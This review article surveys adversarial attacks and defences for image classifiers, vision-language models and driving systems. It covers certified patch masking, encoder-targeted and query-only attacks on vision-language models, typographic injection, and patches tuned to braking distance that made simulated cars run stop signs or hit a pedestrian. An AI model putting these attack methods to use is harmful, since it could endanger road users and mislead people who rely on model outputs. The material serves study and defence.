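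A patch leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, which helps the defender. If the defender covered the patch, the classifier could often still label the picture correctly from what remained, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is.

### Masking a patch without finding it

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, got around this by covering every part of the picture in turn. A patch of 24 by 24 pixels can sit in about 40,000 places on a photograph of 224 by 224, too many to try one by one, so they used fewer and larger masks. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask has to be

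m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. Every possible patch then lies completely under at least one mask.

Three masks, each three pixels wide, are enough to cover a two-pixel patch anywhere on a strip of six pixels. Mask A covers pixels 1 to 3, B covers 3 to 5, and C covers 4 to 6, so at least one mask covers any two neighbouring pixels. The ImageNet experiments used 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 2% of the picture, the formula for mask size gives masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each about 8% of the picture.

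The defence then works as follows:

1. Make one copy of the picture for each mask and classify all the copies. If they all receive the same label, return it.
2. If they don't, find the most common label. Take each copy that received a different label, add every mask in the set to it in turn, and classify the results. If they all keep that copy's label, return it.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the most common label.

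A simple majority vote would fail, because most of the masked copies still show the patch and an attacker may be able to make the classifier give them all the same wrong label. Trusting any copy whose label disagrees with the majority would be just as unsafe, because an attacker could cause that disagreement.

### Why agreement between pairs of masks is a proof

Suppose the strip shows a bus, and the classifier labels the clean strip "bus" under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. An attacker puts a patch on pixels 3 and 4, which only mask B covers completely. In the worst case, the attacker can choose the label of any copy where part of the patch is visible.

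The copy under mask B contains no trace of the patch, so it is identical to the clean strip under mask B and its label is "bus". The copies therefore can't all agree on a wrong label, so step 1 is safe.

If the attacker gets the copies masked by A and C labelled "toaster", that becomes the most common label, and B's copy has a different label. Step 2 then adds A, B and C in turn to B's copy. The patch stays hidden in all three results, so they match the clean strip under the same masks and are all labelled "bus", which is the label the defence returns.

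The attacker might instead change the label of only A's copy to "toaster", hoping that step 2 will accept it. But step 2 also adds mask B to that copy, which hides the patch and restores the label "bus". A's copy fails the test, and step 3 returns the majority label, "bus".

The same reasoning works for any number of masks. A copy with a wrong label must still show part of the patch, so adding the mask that covers the patch always exposes the error. The copy without the patch always passes if the defence tests it. The proof holds for any classifier design and any patch pattern, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

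To certify a test picture, the defender checks that the classifier gives the right label with each mask alone and with each pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 36 + 630 = 666 predictions. A picture that fails the check isn't necessarily vulnerable.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The certificate depends on how accurately the classifier labels masked pictures. Xiang and colleagues trained their classifiers on pictures with two randomly placed squares blanked out. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, looked for the most harmful masks instead. Their method, Greedy Cutout, finds the single mask that raises the loss most, then the second mask that raises it most when added to the first, and trains on the picture with both masks applied. An efficient version needs 26 predictions per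 training picture, whereas trying every pair would take 666.

The table gives percentages on ImageNet for one square patch anywhere in the picture. PatchGuard is an earlier certified defence. The other rows all use the same type of vision transformer, which had a clean accuracy of 84.8% without a defence.

| Defence | Patch size (% of picture) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
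| PatchGuard | 2 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 1 | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| PatchCleanser | 2 | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCleanser | 3 | 83.8 | 59.0 |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 1 | 82.0 | 65.6 |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 2 | 82.0 | 63.1 |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 3 | 82.0 | 62.3 |

PatchCleanser lowered the classifier's clean accuracy by about one point and more than doubled the best earlier certified accuracy. Greedy Cutout helps mainly against larger patches. Compared with Saha and colleagues' own run of PatchCleanser, it raised certified accuracy by 4.2 points for patches covering 3% of the picture but only 0.4 points for those covering 1%, and it lowered clean accuracy by about a point. Certified accuracy falls steadily as patches grow. PatchCleanser's was 20.5% for a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, which covers a quarter of the picture.

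*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher certified accuracy, 75.5% at 2%, with only one round of masking. Its theorems show that at least k masks cover any possible patch, but not that the voting rule withstands an attacker. The rule returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the most common label if there is none. Suppose there are 36 masks, k is 6, and the six masked copies of the image without the patch are labelled "bus". If the attacker changes the labels of the other 30 to "toaster", the rule correctly returns "bus". But if 29 are labelled "toaster" and one is labelled "bus", no label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns "toaster". A certificate would have to rule this case out, so the 75.5% should not count as a certified result in the same sense as the figures in the table.

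### When a mask hides the evidence

A dog in a photograph is usually still recognisable with two squares blanked out, but a speed-limit sign without its digits could show any limit. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. With normally trained classifiers, it certified 1.7% of the signs for a small network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50. The small network misclassified about 3% of signs with a single mask at the border, but between 50% and 59% with any one of the four central masks. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

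The group then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, favouring masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for the ResNet-50. The improvement is partly due to a weak baseline, which left out the training with blanked-out squares that the PatchCleanser paper had already recommended. The robust ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 93.7% with the defence, compared with 99.2% for the normal ResNet-50 without it.

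The group also tested actual patches, computed against the classifier without its defence. These lowered the normal ResNet-50's accuracy to 76.6%. Adding PatchCleanser lowered it slightly further, to 74.6%, while the network trained on masks reached 85.7%. Each figure comes from one training run and 2,000 digital images, so small differences mean little.

### Training on a changing pool of patches

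Adversarial training can also use patches, but a universal patch takes too long to compute afresh at every training step. If the defender computes a few in advance, the network may simply learn to recognise them. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, therefore kept a pool of 1,000 patches and updated it throughout training. For each training picture, their method does the following:

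1. Draw five patches from the pool and choose the one that causes the highest loss.
2. Improve it with five steps of a gradient attack.
3. Train the network on the picture with the improved patch.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one.

Each stored patch has its own target label and step size, which keeps the pool from filling up with near copies of one successful patch. The network changes only slightly at each training step, so a stored patch remains a good starting point and the procedure takes about as much compute as ordinary adversarial training.

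The tests used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel pictures, with patches covering about 14% of each picture. Under the strongest of four attacks, the normal network's accuracy fell from 55% to 2%. The best of three earlier forms of adversarial training had 9% accuracy, and the new method had 53%, compared with 59% on unpatched pictures. The earlier method with 9% had seemed much better at first, with 41% against patches that started from random noise, but it failed against patches that started from a piece of a real picture.

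The method also helped an object detector for traffic lights resist patches. Patches covering 0.45% of the picture lowered the mAP of a normally trained YOLOv3 from 41 to 9. With the best version of the new training, it fell only to 38. The remaining errors included false detections of traffic lights on or near the patch, and the patches that caused them often looked like traffic lights.

These gains are large but not certified, and all the attacks used universal patches. A patch fitted to one known image might do more damage.

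### Detecting and removing the patch

Many defences try to find the patch and erase or smooth it, which takes far fewer predictions than masking every part of the picture. Hayes (2018) looked for dense clusters of pixels with an unusually strong influence on the label, and Naseer and colleagues (2019) smoothed areas with unusually sharp changes in brightness. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments showing that both methods are vulnerable. Such defences rely on features that patches often have but may not need. An attacker who knows that a defence smooths sharp changes in brightness can penalise them when computing the patch, much as Sharif's group did to make its eyeglass frames printable.

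Detectors should be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade them. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests detection both on patches used in training and on new ones. This shows whether a detector has merely memorised its training examples, but it is an easier test than an adaptive attack. The same study found vision transformers markedly more resistant to patches than convolutional networks. However, the patches came from an earlier collection computed on three convolutional networks, so some of that resistance may only reflect poor transfer to a different architecture.

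Detection can also be certified. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, raises an alert when predictions on masked copies of an image disagree in a way that suggests a patch. Xiang and colleagues found that it guaranteed a correct label or an alert on up to 74.3% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image. When they tuned it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy, the figure was about 60%, close to PatchCleanser's own. An attacker can also make the system raise alerts constantly, which is a serious problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over.

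### One patch, a known size and enough time

PatchCleanser's guarantee covers one patch, and the defender has to choose the patch's maximum size in advance. Setting the maximum too high gradually lowers certified accuracy, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the actual patch is larger than the maximum. The choice is difficult for a sticker in a scene because halving the camera's distance to the sticker makes it cover about four times as much of the picture.

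Allowing other patch shapes also lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues combined masks of six shapes to defend against every rectangular patch covering up to 1% of the picture. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square patch to 49.8%.

If the attacker can use two patches, the defence has to replace each mask with a pair, and the certificate has to cover every set of up to four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 such sets. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of the same 500 pictures against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Zhou and colleagues report that two leading certified defences could not certify any picture against two larger patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each about 4.6% of the picture.

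Even with one patch, the defence is slow. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks, while a camera recording 30 frames a second produces a frame every 33 milliseconds. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. An attacker can also slow the defence down by making the classifier label the 36 masked copies differently, which can raise the number of predictions from 36 to 666.

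*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation by moving the masks inside the network. The early layers run only once, and each of their outputs depends on a small area of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them. The defence then masks those outputs and repeats only the later layers. The fastest version runs at about the speed of an undefended network, and its certified accuracy is at least 18 points higher than that of earlier fast defences. It is still less robust than the slow version, because outputs that depend on small areas carry less information about the whole object.

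The certificate also does not apply to individual pictures the system receives in use. The defender computes it on clean test pictures with known labels, whereas a deployed system receives pictures that may already contain a patch. The defender could certify a new picture if the predictions under all pairs of masks match the unmasked prediction. But if a patch has changed the unmasked prediction, the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the predictions no longer match. Zhou and colleagues prove that double masking can therefore never certify a successfully attacked version of a picture it certified when clean.

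The defence MRCert uses up to four masks at once to tell clean pictures from attacked ones. It can guarantee that it will certify both the clean picture and every version with one patch for only 38.7% of ImageNet pictures when the patch is 16 pixels wide, and 15.6% when it is 32. Certifying the 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each.

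## Are vision-language models fooled in the same ways?

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in sentences. It processes the picture with an image encoder, a network much like the classifiers described so far, so faint perturbations and patches work on it too. Because the model can read, an attacker can also mislead it with words placed in the scene. (Attackers have also used altered images to make such models answer requests they would normally refuse. The attacks below only make a model misdescribe a picture.)

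### Attacking the encoder alone

The encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, each describing mainly one small area. A projection module converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model reads them together with the question but never receives the pixels, so if an attacker alters a picture of a tank to make its vectors match those of an ambulance, even a perfect language model would describe an ambulance.

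Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models this way, without computing gradients through the language model. For a target picture z and an encoder v, their targeted attack solves

minimise ‖v(x + δ) − v(z)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attack takes 50 steps of the iterated fast gradient sign method. The encoder contains only 1.6% to 18% of each model's weights, so a step takes far less computation than one through the whole model. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255, the attack made Granite-Vision describe a military tank as an ambulance.

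The group then paired 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random target pictures and asked another language model whether each new description matched the target. The untargeted attack pushed a picture's vectors away from their original values and counted as a success if the new description no longer matched the original. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
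|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2 | 45.9 | 99.8 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 29.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 25.0 | 93.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 1.6 | 93.0 |

As with classifiers, causing some error is much easier than causing a chosen one. Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks, but its untargeted result shows that the attack could still disrupt the model's descriptions, though not steer them. The larger budget, 51 brightness levels, is also well beyond what most researchers would call faint.

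Zini's group presents the focus on the encoder as a departure from earlier work. Six months earlier, however, *Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) already treated encoder-only attacks as an established type.

### Replacing the content at 4/255

Targeted attacks had achieved little at budgets of 4/255 or less, so models seemed robust in that range. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, argue that those attacks were too weak. Many of them compare a single summary vector for the whole picture, which can come close to the target's even when individual areas still show the original. Their attack instead compares the altered picture with the target position by position. If each vector covers 32 by 32 pixels, a 640 by 480 picture has 300 vectors, and the attack moves each one towards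 the target's vector for the same square. It compares the vectors after the projection step, so it covers everything the language model receives from the picture.

They tested 469 pairs of photographs, such as a dog and a cat, altering the first so that the model would mistake it for the second. The attack succeeded only if the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that the picture contained a cat and denied that it contained a dog, each in a separate conversation. On Qwen3-VL, it succeeded for 8.7% of pairs at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 64.4% at 8/255. The rates on Qwen2.5-VL were similar, with 33.0% at 4/255. Zini's attack had succeeded on only 9.2% of pictures with a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, at about three times that budget. The pictures and tests differed, but the lower rate is probably due more to the attack than to the model.

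On videos, the attack succeeded on 35.9% of 128 pairs when each pixel could change by at most 1/255, or one brightness level. The same limit produced almost no complete replacements on photographs. The reason for this difference is unclear, because the number of frames sampled had little effect and the videos and photographs came from different collections.

Zhang and colleagues had the models' weights and fed them the altered pixels directly, with no compression or resizing afterwards, so these figures don't describe an attack that someone could readily deploy. On an older model, LLaVA-1.5, their optimisation did not converge within the 500 steps allowed.

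### When does a description count as wrong?

A tester can check a classifier's answer by comparing two labels, but a vision-language model's description can be partly right, and its wording depends on the question. The measured success rate of an attack therefore depends on which answers count as success. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed that the target object was present in 80.6% of pairs. It met all three conditions in only 38.2%, where it also named the target as the main object and did not report the original.

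Adding a false object and removing the real one are also separate tasks. Zhang's group optimised the picture so that the language model would output the target's name. This worked well on the question used for the optimisation, but the model often still reported the original object, and the strict success rate stayed near 24% even at 16/255. Under an adapted version of another attack, also at 16/255, the model denied the original object in 31% of cases but named the target in only about 0.5%.

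Sometimes the model blended the two pictures. In one successful attack, it described the target picture's tabby cat lying on the original picture's sunlit stone steps. In another, the group altered a film scene so that the model would describe it as a video of someone peeling potatoes, but the model named the main object as a banana, which appeared in neither. Under a strict test, that attack failed, though the answer would still mislead anyone relying on it.

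Studies usually use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Zini's group used Granite-4.0-micro, and Zhang's used GPT-5.6 Sol without checking its verdicts against human judgments. Other studies measure how similar the model's answer is to a target text, which gives an average score instead of a count of successes.

### Driving scenes and commercial models

Makers of commercial models keep the weights private, so an attacker usually has to compute the perturbation on surrogate models and rely on it transferring to the target, as with classifiers. Many vision-language models use encoders related to CLIP, which makes CLIP a natural surrogate. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack that changes one chosen concept in an image works on GPT-4o as well as on open models.

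In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well patches on driving scenes transfer between models. They took 992 street photographs without a stop sign and altered about 1% of each so that its vectors on three CLIP encoders moved towards those of a picture of a stop sign. GPT-4o helped choose a plausible place for the patch. They then asked each model to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives success rates in percent. DAPatch is an earlier patch method, and FOA-Attack is a whole-image method that they confined to a patch of the same size.

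| Model | Weights | DAPatch | FOA-Attack | PhysPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | open | 8.8 | 30.9 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | open | 2.4 | 33.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | open | 1.5 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | private | 1.9 | 34.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | private | 0.4 | 21.0 | 25.4 |
| o3 | private | 0.3 | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | private | 0.6 | 13.4 | 14.5 |

PhysPatch fooled two of the three open models more often than most of the commercial ones, but it fooled GPT-4o most often. The attack did not use the open models' weights, and an attacker who did could probably fool them more often. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not apply to their successors.

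Limiting an attack to a small area seems to make it much less successful. The title of the 2025 M-Attack paper claims a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, for an attack that can alter the whole image. When Guo's group also tested M-Attack, confining it to 1% of a driving scene, it succeeded on 29.4% of pictures with GPT-4o. The two tests used different pictures and targets, so area may not explain the whole difference. Defences also reduced PhysPatch's success on GPT-4o, from 40.3% to 33.9% with JPEG compression and to 16.8% with PAD, a defence designed for patches.

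The evidence that PhysPatch works on a real street is weak. To make the patch inconspicuous, Guo and colleagues kept each colour value within 16 levels of the original, so their patch is a faint perturbation confined to a small area. A printed version would have to match the wall or road behind it almost exactly, but Sharif's group measured an average printing error of more than 16 levels. The real-world test covered ten scenes, and the paper illustrates one success but gives no success rate.

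### Patches found by asking questions

An attacker can also do without a surrogate and search for a patch using only the model's answers. A sentence can help with this search more than a bare label does, because it may move closer to the desired answer before reaching it. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, use this as follows:

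1. Divide the picture into 49 squares, black out each in turn, and rank them by how much the model's answer changes.
2. Fill the top-ranked square with random noise and try many small random changes to it. Average the changes that bring the answer closer to the target text, and move the pattern in that direction.
3. If the answer is still not close enough after 100 rounds, continue with the next square, up to a maximum of four.

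A text encoder scored how close each model's answer was to the target answer, "Unknown". On four older open models, the score rose from 0.37–0.52 on clean pictures to 0.80–0.88 on pictures with optimised patterns in the squares. Blacking out the squares instead gave a score of about 0.47 on the three models tested, so hiding part of the picture does not fully explain the effect.

Similarity averaged 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5. Ai and colleagues set the threshold for a targeted success at 0.8, so these averages don't show that the attack usually worked on commercial models. They also state that an attack typically needs 100 to 300 queries, but 100 rounds with 200 random changes each would take 20,000 queries for a single square. The discrepancy matters to attackers who pay for each query or want to avoid notice.

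Liu, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, use a similar search to make a printable patch. They start with a picture of a real object, keep its texture close to that of the surroundings, and simulate rotation and changes in size and light. On three collections of digital pictures, between 84.5% and 90.1% of the answers from four open models exactly matched the target text, "I don't know". This answer conceals what is in the scene but does not replace it with something false.

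Liu's and Ai's groups each claim to be first, but neither claim holds up well. Liu and colleagues describe their work, published in March 2026, as the first attempt to attack these models in the physical world. A preprint of *PhysPatch* had appeared in August 2025, and *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) had already tested the vision-language models MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA against a method designed for physical attacks. Ai's group claims the first attack that uses only a model's answers, but the printable patch preceded it, and Daizong Liu worked on both papers.

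### Words in the scene

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This typographic attack requires no access to the model's weights, no surrogate model and no optimisation. It exploits the model's ability to read, whereas optimised patterns exploit fragile features that people don't use. Large letters also survive printing and distance better than fine patterns, but anyone who sees the label can read it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that puts readable instructions on physical objects.

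The two kinds of attack can overlap. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams altered pictures from a car's six cameras to make driving models answer questions wrongly. The winning team blurred the objects that mattered to the questions and added lines of yellow text to every picture. In the team's own tests on a substitute model, a judge scored how closely the answers matched those for the clean pictures. The score was 74.5 with blur alone, 64.4 with meaningful words, 58.3 with random characters and 54.4 with meaningless strings selected by a genetic algorithm, so most of the effect did not depend on what the text meant.

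A team that used readable phrases about driving risks led the first round, in which the organisers tested every entry on a known model. When the second round added a hidden model, that team fell to fifth and the team that used meaningless strings rose from fifth to first. The entries also differed in many other ways, so the rankings are only weak evidence about readable words. The contest rewarded any wrong answer, but an attacker who wants a specific one, such as "iPod", still has a good reason to write that word.

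### Robust image encoders

If the encoder is the weak point, a defender can make it robust without changing the language model. FARE does this by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on attacked images, without labels. Delta2 goes further by using adversarial training both when the encoder learns from web images and when the whole model learns to follow instructions.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary LLaVA-1.5 with versions defended by FARE and Delta2. Under attack at 4/255, the ordinary model scored 0% on a standard set of questions about pictures, the FARE version 23% and the Delta2 version 61%. But the defences made the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. When choosing from 30 labels for each of 200 clean photographs, it was right 69.5% of the time without a defence, 61.5% with FARE and 62.0% with Delta2.

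### Does more reasoning help?

A model can also use more computation by reasoning at length before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues found that this protected OpenAI's models against many text attacks but helped little with images. On a set of altered pictures, it lowered the attack's success rate on a vision version of o1 only from 46% to 39%.

McDonald's group suggested that reasoning helps only if the encoder still gives the language model usable information about the attacked picture. They tested this on the same set of altered versions of the 200 photographs, computed on surrogate models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first.

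| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| With FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| With Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the robust models benefited on attacked pictures. Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.5 points, or 13 pictures, which was not significant at their strict threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.042) but would have been at the more common 0.05. The evidence therefore supports a smaller benefit better than no benefit. Two much larger models without robust encoders gained 0.5 and 5 points on a harder version of the task with 1,000 labels.

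A test on InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason, separates the two factors better because the group changed only the model's encoder. Reasoning for thousands of words made the model much more accurate on attacked pictures after the group adversarially fine-tuned the encoder, but helped little before. For one picture of a weevil, the model with the robust encoder mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times while reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and answered incorrectly.

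The group also ran white-box attacks to make a model call a football a cube. As a defence, they added the sentence "A round soccer ball sits in the grass" to the prompt up to five times and told the model to trust the text over the picture. Across 12 tests with a budget of 64/255, this raised the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the Delta2 model from 25 to 63, compared with about 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA-1.5. However, a defender who already knows the right answer has no need to ask the model, and a slower attack may still succeed. At 16/255, no attack fooled the Delta2 model within 100 steps. The successful attack on its football picture at 64/255 gave the ball visible corners, so the model's answer was closer to what the altered picture showed.

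## Does a misread sign make a car misbehave?

A misread sign matters on the road only if it changes what the car does, such as how soon it brakes. Most studies of attacks on signs counted the video frames in which a detector missed or mislabeled the sign, but a car rarely acts on a single frame. These studies did not test whether the attack changed the car's behavior.

### From camera frame to brakes

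A conventional driving system handles a stop sign in four stages:

1. The detector searches one camera frame and reports each object's label and position.
2. The tracker matches detections from successive frames and keeps a list of the objects around the car.
3. The planner uses that list to choose a path and a speed, such as slowing to a halt at the stop line.
4. The controller works the brakes, accelerator and steering to follow the plan. The car's movement then changes the next camera frame, so the system runs in a closed loop.

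The tracker filters out most isolated errors. A typical tracker adds an object only after the detector has reported it in H frames in a row, and deletes it only after the detector has missed it in R frames in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that, of two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, and Autoware uses H = 3 and R = 5. Under either setting, the two-frame "sports ball" error from Lu's drive-by test would not have reached the planner.

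At 20 camera frames a second, six missed frames last 0.3 seconds. If an attack hides a sign in half of all frames at random, the chance that it hides the sign in six given frames in a row is 1 in 64. One research tracker waits for 40 missed frames, or two seconds, and a car at 35 miles an hour travels 31 metres in that time.

The distance at which the errors occur also matters. A car that travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration a needs

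v²/(2a)

to stop. With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres at 25 miles an hour, 15 metres at 30 and 20 metres at 35. A car that first registers the sign any closer than this can't stop at the line. An attacker who wants the car to run the sign therefore has to keep it off the tracker's list until the car reaches this point.

### The stop-sign simulation

Wang and colleagues measured how often detectors missed altered stop signs on a real road, then used a simulator to find out whether a car would run the signs. They chose five combinations of attack and detector, including a version of the Eykholt group's sticker attack that targets detectors. They printed full-size signs and filmed them with a phone along a car's line of travel, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They divided that distance into nine ranges and ran at least 400 frames from each through the detector.

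The driving was simulated. A virtual car approached an ordinary stop sign, and the software randomly deleted detections of the sign at the rates measured on the road. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of the frames filmed at a given distance, the virtual car lost 60% of its detections at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

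The strongest attack hid the sign from YOLOv2 71.2% of the time, averaged over the nine ranges. The figures for the other four combinations were 53.3%, 53.1%, 41.0% and 5.2%. Yet the group reports that no attack made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. The tracker always had the sign on its list before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 miles an hour, the car had to start braking about 15 metres away. Under one of the attacks on it, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. At that rate, the chance of missing six particular frames in a row is less than one in a million.

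The 71.2% also overstates the stickers' effect, because YOLOv2 never found even a clean sign from more than 20 metres away. Its average miss rate for the clean sign over the same nine ranges was 66.4%, so the stickers added less than five percentage points. Between 10 and 15 metres, just before a car at 25 miles an hour has to brake, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one, in 76.2% of frames compared with 71.3%.

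The zero violations also need qualification. When the group later compared these attacks with improved ones, it included only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign, which left only 25 miles an hour for YOLOv2. The simulation also deleted detections at random, which spread the misses out. On a real road, glare or an awkward angle might cause many misses in a row, and a tracker is more likely to drop a sign after one long gap than after many short ones. The simulation may therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they were.

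### Attacks designed around braking distance

Wang and colleagues blamed the failure on how the attackers had trained their patches. Earlier attacks used expectation over transformation with sign sizes drawn evenly from a wide range, including sizes that the camera records only when it is too late to brake.

A sign's width in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed sees the sign small for much longer than it sees it large. The sign takes twice as long to grow from 30 pixels to 60 as from 60 to 120, and the time spent near size s is proportional to 1/s². The redesigned attack, SysAdv, samples sizes in these proportions. It also uses only distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign.

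The table gives results in percent, and a dash marks a speed that the group left out of the comparison. The original attacks caused no violations at any of the speeds shown.

| Attack and detector | Signs missed, original | Signs missed, redesigned | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLOv2 | 71.2 | 87.8 | 100 | – | – |
| Poster, YOLOv3 | 53.3 | 70.4 | 40 | 100 | – |
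| Poster, YOLOv5 | 41.0 | 62.3 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average, while the share of missed signs rose by only 17 to 21 points. The redesigned attacks had moved more of their success to the distances where the car makes its decision. Changing only the mix of sizes produced violations in 20% of runs on average, and changing only the range of distances produced them in 28%, so the attack needed both. (The 10% in the last row also needed an extra term that smooths the pattern.)

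Higher speeds helped the attacker. A faster car has to start braking farther away, where the sign is small and easier to hide.

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLOv5 test at 35 miles an hour with gentle braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, which lengthens the braking distance to about 36 metres. The original attack then caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. YOLOv5 detected a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames at that distance, so the car might have run some of these signs without any attack.

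Although the original attacks failed on stop signs, one aimed at pedestrian detection did cause collisions. The group tested a patterned T-shirt that another group had designed to hide its wearer from detectors. The virtual car hit a pedestrian wearing the original shirt in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. A redesigned shirt raised this to 82%. The simulated car relied on its camera to find the pedestrian. Checking the camera against lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, might prevent some of these collisions.

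### Tests on commercial cars

The simulated car used published detectors, and the attacker had their weights. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried similar attacks on four commercial car models, which they did not name. They used three published methods for hiding signs, choosing each because it had already worked against a model it had not been trained on. They computed the patterns using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then drove each car past the printed signs at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car's dashboard did not display the sign.

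Of 30 combinations of car, sign type, attack and surrogate model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. In one of those papers, Jia and colleagues had reported fooling a commercial car, but their success did not carry over to most other cars and signs in the wider test.

Both successes were against one car's stop-sign recognition, which failed in all three runs under two of the six attack set-ups and in none under the other four. If chance had decided each run, some combinations should have succeeded once or twice out of three. The all-or-nothing pattern suggests instead that a given sign either fools a given car's software or doesn't, at least under unchanged conditions. A low average success rate therefore doesn't mean that the risk is low for someone who owns the vulnerable car.

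However, three runs per combination is a small sample, and no car's braking was tested. The 51.6% is also not directly comparable with the car test's results, because studies of this kind usually count frames, while the car test counted whole drives.

### How memory changes the odds

Part of the gap may come from a feature that Wang's group discovered during the tests and calls spatial memorization. Cars with this feature store a sign's type and position until they have passed it. According to the group's conference slides, the researchers showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. Three of the four car models still displayed the sign.

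With this design, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed every time the car could store it, while an attacker who wants to fake one has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has m chances to store a sign on its approach, and the attack succeeds with probability fᵢ on chance i. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of success over the whole approach are

hiding: f₁·f₂·…·f_m

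faking: 1 − (1 − f₁)·(1 − f₂)·…·(1 − f_m).

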